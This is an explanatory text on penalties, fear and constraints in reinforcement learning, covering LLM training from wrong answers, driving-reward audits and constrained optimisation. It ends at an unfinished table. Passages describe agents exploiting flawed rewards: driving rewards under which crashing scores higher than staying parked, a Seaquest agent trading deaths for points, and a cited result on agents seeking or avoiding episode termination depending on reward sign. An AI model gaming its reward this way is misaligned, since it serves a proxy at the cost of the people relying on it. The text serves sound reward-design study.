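Researchers have recently used language models to test how much an agent can learn from negative updates only. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token by a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The arithmetic is therefore much like the robot's, but with many thousands of options.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They use "negative reinforcement" to mean penalising wrong answers, which psychologists would call punishment. One version of the model learned only from its wrong answers, another learned only from its right ones, and a third used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns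 from both. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each version solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
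| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On the MATH test, the model trained only by penalizing wrong answers did almost as well as PPO on the first attempt, and its answers stayed varied. The model trained by rewarding right answers settled on a few solutions and, with 256 attempts per problem, solved fewer problems than it had before training. The AIME results show the same pattern at 256 attempts, but that test has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gap is a difference of three problems.

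This seems to contradict the claim that a penalty does not indicate the right action. According to Zhu and colleagues, the probability removed from a wrong token goes to the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already were. That works when the model already gives the right answer a reasonable chance. Their model could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts before this training, but a robot that starts with random weights has no such advantage.

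Training on mistakes alone also tends to become unstable. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably over hundreds of training steps. Including right answers at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this, and the model trained that way scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), two runs with identical settings gave most of the weight to wrong answers. One stayed fairly stable, but the other collapsed after about step 78.

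*R³L* (2026) offers an explanation for collapses of this kind. If most of a model's likely answers are wrong and it has few good ones to reinforce, penalties scatter probability from the wrong answers across the vocabulary, and the output becomes increasingly random. But the effect of a penalty depends heavily on how likely the penalised choice was. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that penalising an unlikely token makes the model's choices less random, just as punishing the robot for staying pushed it further towards the short route. Restricting these penalties made the choices more random and caused training to collapse.

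Most of the tokens in a wrong answer are also harmless. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that ordinary grammatical words appear in good and bad reasoning alike, so penalising all of them can damage a model's basic abilities. The punished rat presents the same problem, since it may have connected the shock with the lever or with the whole corner of the cage. The paper also criticises an older method, unlikelihood training, whose loss for each unwanted token is −log(1 − π), where π is the probability the model gives that token. The loss grows without limit as π approaches 1, so the largest penalties fall on the tokens the model is surest of, such as punctuation. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the update shrinks towards zero for such tokens.

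Most practical training combines rewards and penalties, and the penalties may then have a different effect. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether earlier updates had moved a model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. When a model learned only from unwanted examples, the negative updates did move it towards its final answers. Under PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, the positive updates moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative ones mostly moved it away. Wang and colleagues think these negative updates keep the model exploring, which fits what Chung's group found with three options. The evidence is indirect, because moving away from the final answers does not prove that the model was finding better ones.

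### When the sign of a reward matters

If every episode has the same length, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. In episodes of 100 steps, for example, adding 5 to every reward raises the return of every policy by 500. A designer could turn every penalty into a small positive reward in this way.

The constant can still affect learning. In policy-gradient methods, a baseline that tracks the average return cancels it out, but a value network has no such correction. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to starting the network with different values. Networks usually start with values near 0. If all rewards are negative, actions the agent has tried soon have values below 0, so the untried ones look better and the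 agent explores. Untried actions look worse if all rewards are positive, so the agent repeats those it has already tried. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, subtracting a constant from every reward helped the agent find the way out.

This means an agent trained only on penalties may explore more than one trained only on rewards, the reverse of what one might expect from an animal. But the effect is unreliable. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) notes that a network's high starting values may not stay high for actions the agent has not tried.

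The sign of the reward matters much more if the agent can end the episode, because everything after the end counts as 0. Suppose a robot receives −1 per step and has 100 steps to go. Without discounting, carrying on is worth −100, so driving down the stairs for a penalty of 50 is better if it ends the episode. If 2 is added to every reward, carrying on is worth +100, and staying off the stairs is better. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent avoids actions that would certainly end its existence if rewards are never negative, but seeks them out if rewards are between −1 and 0. Designers who penalise an agent at every step should therefore check whether it would score higher by ending the episode early.

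### Fears that never get corrected

Artificial agents are also prone to sampling asymmetry, the bias that slows extinction in animals. Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and argued that people and organisations can appear risk-averse simply because they repeat what has worked.

This can happen in the two-route task. With a penalty of 3 for accidents, the short route gives an average reward of 9.35 and the long route 5.91. Suppose a robot tries each route once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. One time in twenty, its first trip on the short route ends in an accident, which leaves that route with an estimate of −3. The robot never takes it again, so the estimate never changes.

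Overestimates tend to correct themselves because the agent repeats actions it values highly. If the short route caused accidents on 60% of trips, a robot with a lucky first trip would value it at 10, take it again, and soon discover the risk. An agent gets less experience of actions it underestimates, so the errors that remain are mostly underestimates, which make it avoid too much, as Solomon's dogs did.

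Occasional random choices help, but slowly. If the robot picks one of its three options at random on 10% of trips, it takes the short route about once in 30 trips. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 12 safe trips on that route to raise its estimate from −3 to above 6. That takes about 360 trips in total, and more if one of the 12 ends in another accident. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that use an option less when they think it is worse, even if they don't abandon it.

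Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. A robot that values the short route at 9 and has a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate only to 7.8 after one accident, so it keeps using the route and the estimate can recover. But it would also keep using a route that really was dangerous for longer, and the accidents in the meantime might hurt someone.

### Dangers that the agent forgets

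The hot stove effect depends on an estimate that doesn't change while the agent stays away. In a network the estimate can drift, because the weights keep changing as the agent learns about other things. If both weights in the tiny network for wet and shiny floors are −5, a wet, shiny floor has a value of −10. The robot now avoids wet floors but crosses dry, shiny ones every day without trouble, which gradually raises the "shiny" weight to 0. This raises the value of a wet, shiny floor to −5 without the robot going near one.

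*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) argues that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning as a network trains on new data, makes DQN agents repeat their worst mistakes indefinitely. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experiences, called a replay buffer. While the agent behaves well, the buffer fills with safe experiences and the old accidents drop out. The policy can then drift back to the danger. A larger penalty does not solve this, because it drops out of the buffer too. Even if the buffer keeps everything, accidents become a vanishing share of it.

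Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move takes it 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. If the player goes beyond either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right until a certain position and left beyond it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right, and fell off.

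Even experiences unrelated to the danger can weaken a network's aversion. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in animals, whose avoidance outlasts the danger because so little of their later experience weakens it.

### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe occurs, the states within the fear radius before it go into a danger buffer, and earlier states from the episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep every example, so half of the fear model's training examples still come from that buffer however long the agent avoids catastrophe.

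The fear model then changes the DQN's target (leaving out discounting) to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets how strongly fear counts. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and no step could earn more than about 1, so even a 10% chance of catastrophe outweighed the reward for several steps.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to act on the warning. Five steps were enough in Adventure Seeker. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some early runs with a short radius went badly because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall, so Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps. They also tried training the DQN more often on stored catastrophes, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needed a danger zone around the catastrophe.

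Fear could also reduce the agent's reward by keeping it away from good states. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an agent that learns the best policy under fear loses at most λε in average reward per step. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 when λ = 0.5 but 0.4 when λ = 40, which is a weak guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. The proof assumes an accurate fear model. A second result shows that the loss from an inaccurate one shrinks with more training examples, but neither result limits the number of catastrophes.

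The design resembles the arrangement in animals, where a Pavlovian system predicts harm and a separate system learns actions. Other designs copy the brain's fear circuits more closely. As in animals, the agent's fear may never fade completely, because the old examples stay in the danger buffer even if someone puts a fence along the edge of the hill. The agent also has to experience catastrophes before it can fear them, and it needs a designer's rule to identify each one.

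In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tested agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored more and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

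In Seaquest, a submarine game, intrinsic fear raised the score considerably, but the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing in which the points gained outweighed the extra deaths, even with the fear model's added penalty for danger.

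## Setting the size of a penalty

The simplest way to make the robot in the two-route task averse to accidents is to give it a penalty P for each one. The short route then earns 10 on 95% of trips and loses P on the other 5%, so its average return is 9.5 − 0.05P. The long route averages 5.94 − 0.01P and staying at the depot always returns 0, so the best option depends on P.

| Penalty | Best option | Accidents per 1,000 trips |
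|---|---|---|
| Below 89 | Short route | 50 |
| 89 to 594 | Long route | 10 |
| Above 594 | Stay | 0 |

The accident rate changes only at the two thresholds. Raising the penalty from 10 to 80 has no effect on a robot with accurate estimates of its average returns, but raising it from 80 to 100 prevents four accidents in five. A designer who tried 10, 40 and 80 might wrongly conclude that penalties do not work on this robot.

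The thresholds also depend on skill. Suppose a novice robot has accidents on 30% of short trips and 10% of long ones. Its averages are 7 − 0.3P and 5.4 − 0.1P, so it takes the short route when P is below 8, the long route when P is between 8 and 54, and stays at the depot when P is above 54. At P = 100, the skilled robot takes the long route and averages 4.94. The novice would average −4.6 on that route, so it stays at the depot and never gets the practice it needs to improve. No fixed penalty makes both robots take the long route, because any penalty below 54 leaves the skilled robot on the short route and any penalty above 54 keeps the novice at the depot.

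Even the skilled robot may stop working at P = 100 if it must learn its average returns from experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, one accident lowers its estimate for the long route from 4.94 to about −5.6, so staying then looks better. A large penalty therefore worsens sampling asymmetry, although a lower learning rate again reduces it.

### The indifference test

It is hard to tell from a number like 100 how much risk a reward function tolerates. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test that converts the penalty into a distance per crash, which a designer can compare with human driving. It needs no training run:

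1. Choose three trips: one that crashes halfway, one in which the car stays parked, and one that reaches its destination.
2. Add up the rewards for each trip, without discounting, to get G(crash), G(idle) and G(success).
3. Check that the crash has the lowest return and the success the highest. If crashing scores higher than staying parked, the reward function has already failed.
4. Solve G(idle) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash) for p.
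5. Multiply the length of a successful trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5 to get the kilometres per crash.

Here p is the success rate at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. At that rate, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the extra 0.5 counts the half trip driven before the crash.

Suppose success returns 10, a crash returns −90, staying parked returns 0, and a trip is 10 km long. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p = 90/100 = 0.9. That is nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 95 km if the crash happens halfway through a trip. Under this reward function, a car that crashes every 100 km has a higher expected return than one that stays parked.

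The designer can also choose an acceptable distance per crash first and calculate the penalty from it. In the same example, a standard of 100,000 km per crash would require a return of about −100,000 for a crash, ten thousand times the size of the reward for a successful trip. A designer who sets the penalty by intuition is unlikely to make it that large.

For the delivery robot on the long route at P = 100, p is 100/106, or 94.3%. The robot should therefore work if its risk is below 5.7%. The skilled robot meets this condition, but the novice doesn't.

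### What published driving rewards tolerate

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. They could calculate the returns for nine of those ten. Seven of the nine reward functions preferred crashing halfway to staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16–17-year-old in the United States. The most cautious one would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it.)

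One likely reason is that designers chose the numbers by trial and error. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward this way until the agent drove acceptably. This method favors penalties that a half-trained agent can cope with.

A later paper, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), sorted rewards by the objectives they covered and did not repeat the calculation. It found that designers still set collision penalties by hand, often giving a minor bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. It also repeated the warning that an agent stuck behind an obstacle may do better by crashing into it if the penalties for waiting add up. The only procedure it found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' set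 of manual checks, which includes the indifference test.

Applying the test to more recent rewards suggests that practice has changed little. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a simulated car earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and loses at most 1 + 0.1v for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second. With the maximum penalty, a car that crashes at 10 m/s after four of the eight waypoints earns 1 and loses 2, for a return of −1, while a successful trip returns 2. The table compares this reward with three others, counting only the main terms and assuming the same speed where speed matters.

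| Reward function | Success | Crash | p | Trip lengths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, highest penalty | 1 | −4 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), collision with a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.29 | 0.9 |

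All four rank a crash below staying parked, which most of the older rewards did not, although the progress rewards left out of the last row could reverse its order. But the trips are short. In the first row, eight waypoints take about 40 seconds, or 400 metres at 10 m/s, so the reward would tolerate a crash every 400 metres. In the second, an episode lasts 15 seconds, which gives a crash about every 225 metres. Four examples are not an audit, but none of these penalties is anywhere near a realistic size. (The last reward is not that agent's only protection, because its designers also put a limit on risk.)

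Some designers also penalise standing still. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applies at every step, a few steps of idling add up to a larger penalty than a collision.

A reward that fails the test can still produce a careful driver. The test compares driving at a given risk with not driving, but an agent that can reduce its risk without losing reward will do so even if the penalty is small. For example, if practice reduced the short route's risk to zero, the delivery robot would be safe there whatever the penalty. This may explain the results of *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving among copies of itself. According to Sisask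 and colleagues, whose reward follows the same design, this policy went more than 3 million simulated km between incidents.

This kind of safety depends on the training conditions. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a simpler policy among copies of itself and tested it in 1,000 difficult traffic scenes, where any collision the policy caused reduced its score for the scene to zero. It averaged 59 out of 100 when similar policies drove the other cars, but 37 when the other cars followed recordings of human drivers. The second test was harsh because the recorded cars could not react. Still, a small penalty gives an agent little reason to choose safety over progress when it meets unfamiliar traffic.

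Another way to improve a driving reward is to penalise danger before a crash, as Abouelazm and colleagues recommend. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added graded penalties for risk, and the share of runs in dense traffic that ended in a collision fell from about 62% to 38.8%. Knox and colleagues, however, are wary of rewards that guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, because such rewards can change which policy is best. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

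### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues consider an objection to their test. A learner that drives badly may correctly learn that, under a realistic penalty, it should not drive at all. It then stops moving and never improves, as the novice did at P = 100. Agents have also got stuck like this in real experiments. On this view, a lenient penalty is needed to let the agent gain experience.

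They reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its realistic value as the agent improves, or begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. They stress that the realistic penalty should still define the task and the smaller one is only a temporary aid to learning.

For example, suppose that halfway through its training, the novice delivery robot has accidents on 15% of short trips and 5% of long ones.

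| Stage | Risk on short route | Risk on long route | Penalties for which the long route is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 10% | 8 to 54 |
| Halfway | 15% | 5% | 28 to 114 |
| Skilled | 5% | 1% | 89 to 594 |

The ranges for the novice and the skilled robot do not overlap, but each overlaps with the range for the halfway stage. A penalty of 40 keeps the robot on the long route until it reaches the halfway stage, and 100 keeps it on that route from then on, so raising the penalty once is enough. Starting from zero would be a mistake in this task, because below P = 8 the novice takes the short route and has an accident on nearly one trip in three. The other remedy, having the robot begin by copying an experienced one, would also work. The robot would then start at the halfway stage, so the designer could use 100 from the first trip.

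The designer has to judge when to raise the penalty. If they raise it to 100 while the accident risk on the long route is still 8%, the robot stops making trips. But five accidents in 100 trips are consistent with a true risk of anything from about 2% to 11%, so the designer needs several hundred trips to be reasonably sure of the risk. If the risk falls steadily from 10% to 5% over 300 trips, the robot will have had about 22 accidents. Lowering the penalty keeps the robot making trips despite these accidents but does not prevent them. They don't matter in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable on a pavement.

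Sisask and colleagues avoid having to choose the moment by using a method from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Each simulated car gets a random collision penalty and observes its value, so a single network learns to drive under many penalties. After training, the designer sets the penalty to the top of the range. If the delivery robot's penalty varied evenly between 0 and 200, it would be below 54 on about a quarter of trips. The novice would practise on those trips, and what it learned could help on the others because the same network controls them all. But the cars in the study never trained with a realistic penalty, because the range stopped at 1 + 0.1v.

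Chow and colleagues, who also had to get beginners to practise, did it by confining their rats near the lever.

### How large a penalty guarantees safety

If the designer knows enough about the task, a formula can give a penalty large enough to make the best policy safe. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive such a formula for a deterministic world, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Some states are irrecoverable, such as when a car has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. Thomas and colleagues assume that an accident follows any irrecoverable state within H* steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every step forever.

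With rewards between r_min and r_max, a dangerous action can then earn at most r_max for H* steps, followed by −C forever. A safe policy earns at least r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe policy is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

The table shows this calculation for a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The last column gives the single penalty, applied at the moment of the accident, that is equivalent to receiving −C forever.

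| Reward per step | H* | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| −1 to 1 | 10 | 1.21 | 121 |

The penalty must be larger when the accident comes later, because the agent collects more reward in the meantime and discounts the accident more heavily. It must also be larger when rewards are negative, because the accident has to be worse than carrying on, which can return as low as −100 in the last row.

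Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts ten steps ahead and recalculates the penalty, C, from the rewards observed so far. On four simulated robots, it earned at least as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the safety violations. When they set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies a single penalty at the moment of failure, in a deterministic world with an upper limit on the time between losing control and failing. It proves that a finite threshold exists, and that under any penalty above it, the agent's best policy is also the best of all the safe policies. In theory, then, a penalty cannot be too large. The two-route task is different because both routes always carry some risk. Staying at the depot is the only safe policy there, so any penalty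 above 594 makes the robot useless. In a deterministic world with a safe way to do the job, a huge penalty would not stop the robot from doing it.

Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 per unit of time while on a shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off it. With a discounting time constant of 1 and a shelf that takes five units of time to cross, their formula gives a penalty threshold of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and 39 if it lasts three. They therefore suggest penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is crossing the edge rather than hitting the ground.

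The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task, any penalty above zero was enough for a safe value function when the satellite earned a reward only for resting at the right height. When it earned up to 1 per step for being near that height at any speed, a safe value function required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on a course that was bound to end in failure.

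These proofs concern the best possible policy, which an agent may never find. Massiani and colleagues note that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration. They also note that their argument does not hold when a neural network stores the values, because the penalty then affects the values of safe states too. Both problems favor a penalty only moderately above the threshold.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance by looking for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. If rewards are never negative, any penalty above r_max × D/C is large enough. D is the longest expected duration of an episode, and C (unrelated to the C above) is the smallest difference any change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. In the two-route task, r_max is 10, D is 1 and C is 0.01 (the difference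 between staying and taking the long route), so any penalty above 1,000 keeps the robot at the depot. Any penalty above 594 also does so, which contradicts *ROSARL*'s claim that no penalty smaller than the formula's value would work.

The algorithm estimates the penalty during training. The penalty starts at zero and rises automatically with the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has seen. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, agents trained this way failed far less often than agents trained with constraints, but they earned less reward and took very cautious routes. The algorithm leaves out C, because C is hard to estimate. In the two-route task, the penalty would therefore stop rising at roughly 10, and the skilled robot would keep taking the short route.

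A designer may also want an intermediate accident rate, such as 3%. The robot could achieve this by choosing each route half the time. At P = 89 both routes return 5.05, so an even mixture is optimal, but so is always taking the short route. At any other penalty one route is better than the other, so the robot has no reason to mix them. Massiani and colleagues show more generally that when the acceptable risk is above zero, even the ideal penalty may allow the agent to exceed it.

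## Using a constraint in place of a penalty

Suppose the robot's owner can tolerate two accidents per 100 trips. No fixed penalty reliably gives this intermediate rate, but the designer can set it directly by modeling the task as a constrained Markov decision process, with a cost of 1 per accident and a limit d of 0.02 on the expected cost per trip.

### The best policy under a 2% limit

If the robot always takes the short route, it exceeds the limit of 0.02 accidents per trip, and if it always takes the long route, its accident rate is only half the limit, so it should mix the two. If it takes the short route on a fraction q of trips, its accident rate is 0.05q + 0.01(1 − q), which equals 0.02 when q = 0.25. The robot then earns an average of 0.25 × 9.5 + 0.75 × 5.94 = 6.83 per trip, compared with 5.94 on the long route alone.

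An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm has no place for a limit, so designers combine the reward and the constraint in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximising L is the same as maximising the return with a penalty of λ per accident, because the term λd is the same for every policy. For any policy within the limit, L is at least as high as the return. The maximum of L is therefore at least as high as the best return the constraint allows. The designer looks for the λ that makes this maximum as low as possible.

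| Multiplier | Policy with the highest L | Highest L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short route | 9.50 |
| 50 | Short route | 8.00 |
| 89 | Any mixture of the two routes | 6.83 |
| 200 | Long route | 7.94 |
| 700 | Stay | 14.00 |

The minimum is 6.83, at a multiplier of 89, and it equals the best constrained return. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that these two numbers are equal for constrained problems in general.

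However, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. With a multiplier of 89, as with a fixed penalty of that size, the robot has no reason to choose 25% over 0% or 100%. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give another example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available at each step. But under any fixed weighting of the three rewards, either the best policy neglects one of the required regions or all policies are equally good.

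### Adjusting the multiplier during training

In practice, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier as the agent learns:

1. Run the current policy for a number of trips and record the rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Change the multiplier to λ + η(average cost − d), or to 0 if the result is negative.
4. Repeat.

The step size η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier moves. Suppose η is 100, the multiplier starts at 0, and the robot always switches immediately to the better route. On the short route the average cost is 0.05, so the multiplier rises by 3 per round and takes 30 rounds to pass 89. The robot then switches to the long route, where the multiplier falls by 1 per round. From then on, it takes three rounds on the long route to undo one round on the short route, so the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time, as the constraint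 requires.

The policies are right only on average, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest one gets an accident rate of either 5% or 1%. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same switching in their example. They suggest giving the agent the multiplier as an input and continuing to update it after deployment, so that the multiplier records how far past costs have exceeded the limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, also object to guarantees about the average over training, because caution in some rounds can offset violations in others. A designer also can't get a policy that behaves like the average by averaging the weights of all the networks from training.

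The constraint does solve the problem of the novice, which stopped making trips under a penalty that suited the skilled robot. With the limit at 2%, the best policies are:

| Stage | Risk on short and long routes | Best policy | Reward per trip | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% and 10% | Long route on 20% of trips, otherwise stay | 1.08 | 54 |
| Halfway | 15% and 5% | Long route on 40% of trips, otherwise stay | 2.28 | 114 |
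| Skilled | 5% and 1% | Short route on 25% of trips, otherwise long | 6.83 | 89 |

The novice still takes the long route on one trip in five, so it keeps practising. As it improves, the same limit allows more of these trips, and the designer doesn't have to decide when to raise a penalty. The novice gains practice more slowly than under a penalty of 40, where it practises on every trip but has accidents on 10% of them.

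If a run of accidents keeps the robot at the depot, its cost drops to zero and the multiplier falls until trips look worthwhile again. This works only if the robot estimates reward and cost separately. A single combined estimate learned under a high multiplier would stay low, because the robot would get no new experience to correct it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier can change quickly.

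One disadvantage is that the multiplier falls whenever accidents are rarer than the limit, even if they are rare only because the robot is being careful. The robot then becomes less careful while the danger remains, unlike Solomon's dogs, which went on avoiding a shock that was no longer there. The limit in effect becomes a target, and the skilled robot has 20 accidents per 1,000 trips under the constraint, twice as many as under a fixed penalty of 100.

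The method also assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. In the two-route task, staying at the depot always does. In a task that requires active avoidance, such as braking for pedestrians, there may be no such policy. If there is none, the multiplier rises indefinitely, and the reward has less and less influence on what the agent learns.

### Why the cost oscillates

A real agent needs time to learn a new policy after the multiplier changes. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example, the policy should have switched at about round 382,000 of training, when one multiplier passed the threshold for switching, but it did not switch until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime.

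This delay makes the cost swing above and below the limit. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so the penalty is strongest just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below. The multiplier then falls until the cost is too high again. Updating the multiplier more slowly, as the convergence proofs assume, gives the policy time to adjust, but the agent may then violate the limit for many rounds before the penalty is large enough. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out that an actor-critic agent already learns at two speeds and that a multiplier adds a third, which makes training hard to tune.

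Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error. They used a PID controller instead, which adds a term proportional to the current error and another that responds when the cost is rising. Suppose the limit is 50, the accumulated error is 300 and the integral weight is 0.01. Integral control alone sets the multiplier to 3 whether the latest cost is 60 or 40. Adding a proportional term with a weight of 0.1 makes it 4 at a cost of 60 and 2 at a cost of 40, so the penalty falls as soon as the cost does.

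They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept the reward high, and the third term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. Raising the integral weight also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then fluctuated so much that the agent earned less reward. A later method, in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and it was tested only in simulation.

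The scale of the reward also affects how long the multiplier takes to adjust. If the delivery robot earned 60 and 100 instead of 6 and 10, the 2% limit would stay the same, but the multiplier would have to reach 890. With the same step size, this would take about 300 rounds instead of 30. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically when they multiplied or divided all the rewards by ten.

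### Limiting each update

Trust-region methods calculate a new multiplier at every update instead of accumulating one over many updates. The best known, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017), estimates at each update how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within its limit and the action probabilities close to their current values. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no permitted change would fix it, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost.

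Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route on 10% of trips, and each update can change that share by at most ten percentage points. The first update raises it to 20%, which gives an accident rate of 1.8%. The second raises it only to 25%, because going higher would exceed the accident limit. CPO can therefore settle on the mixture that a simple multiplier produces only by switching between routes.

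CPO can still exceed the limit when it uses a neural network, because the predictions are approximate and the measured cost is noisy. Each update also takes much more computation than an update in a multiplier method. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

### Penalties and barriers that imitate a constraint

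Penalty methods keep the limit but don't use a multiplier. They subtract a penalty that depends on how far the average cost exceeds the limit, so accidents bring no penalty while the average stays within it. A common choice is a weight ρ (rho) times the square of the excess, which is smooth and so convenient for training.

A squared penalty always lets the agent exceed the limit slightly. Near the 2% limit, the delivery robot gains 0.89 in reward for each extra percentage point of risk, which is a slope of 89 when risk is written as a fraction. The squared penalty is flat at the limit, so a very small excess adds more reward than penalty. The robot stops where the two slopes match, at 2ρ × excess = 89, where ρ is the penalty weight. This gives an excess of 44.5/ρ. Multiplying the weight by ten cuts the excess to a tenth, but no finite weight removes it.

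The table compares this squared penalty with two alternatives. One penalises the excess itself. The other, a logarithmic barrier, adds the term (1/τ) log(d − cost) to the objective. This term falls steeply as the cost approaches the limit d from below.

| Method | Weight | Accident rate | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
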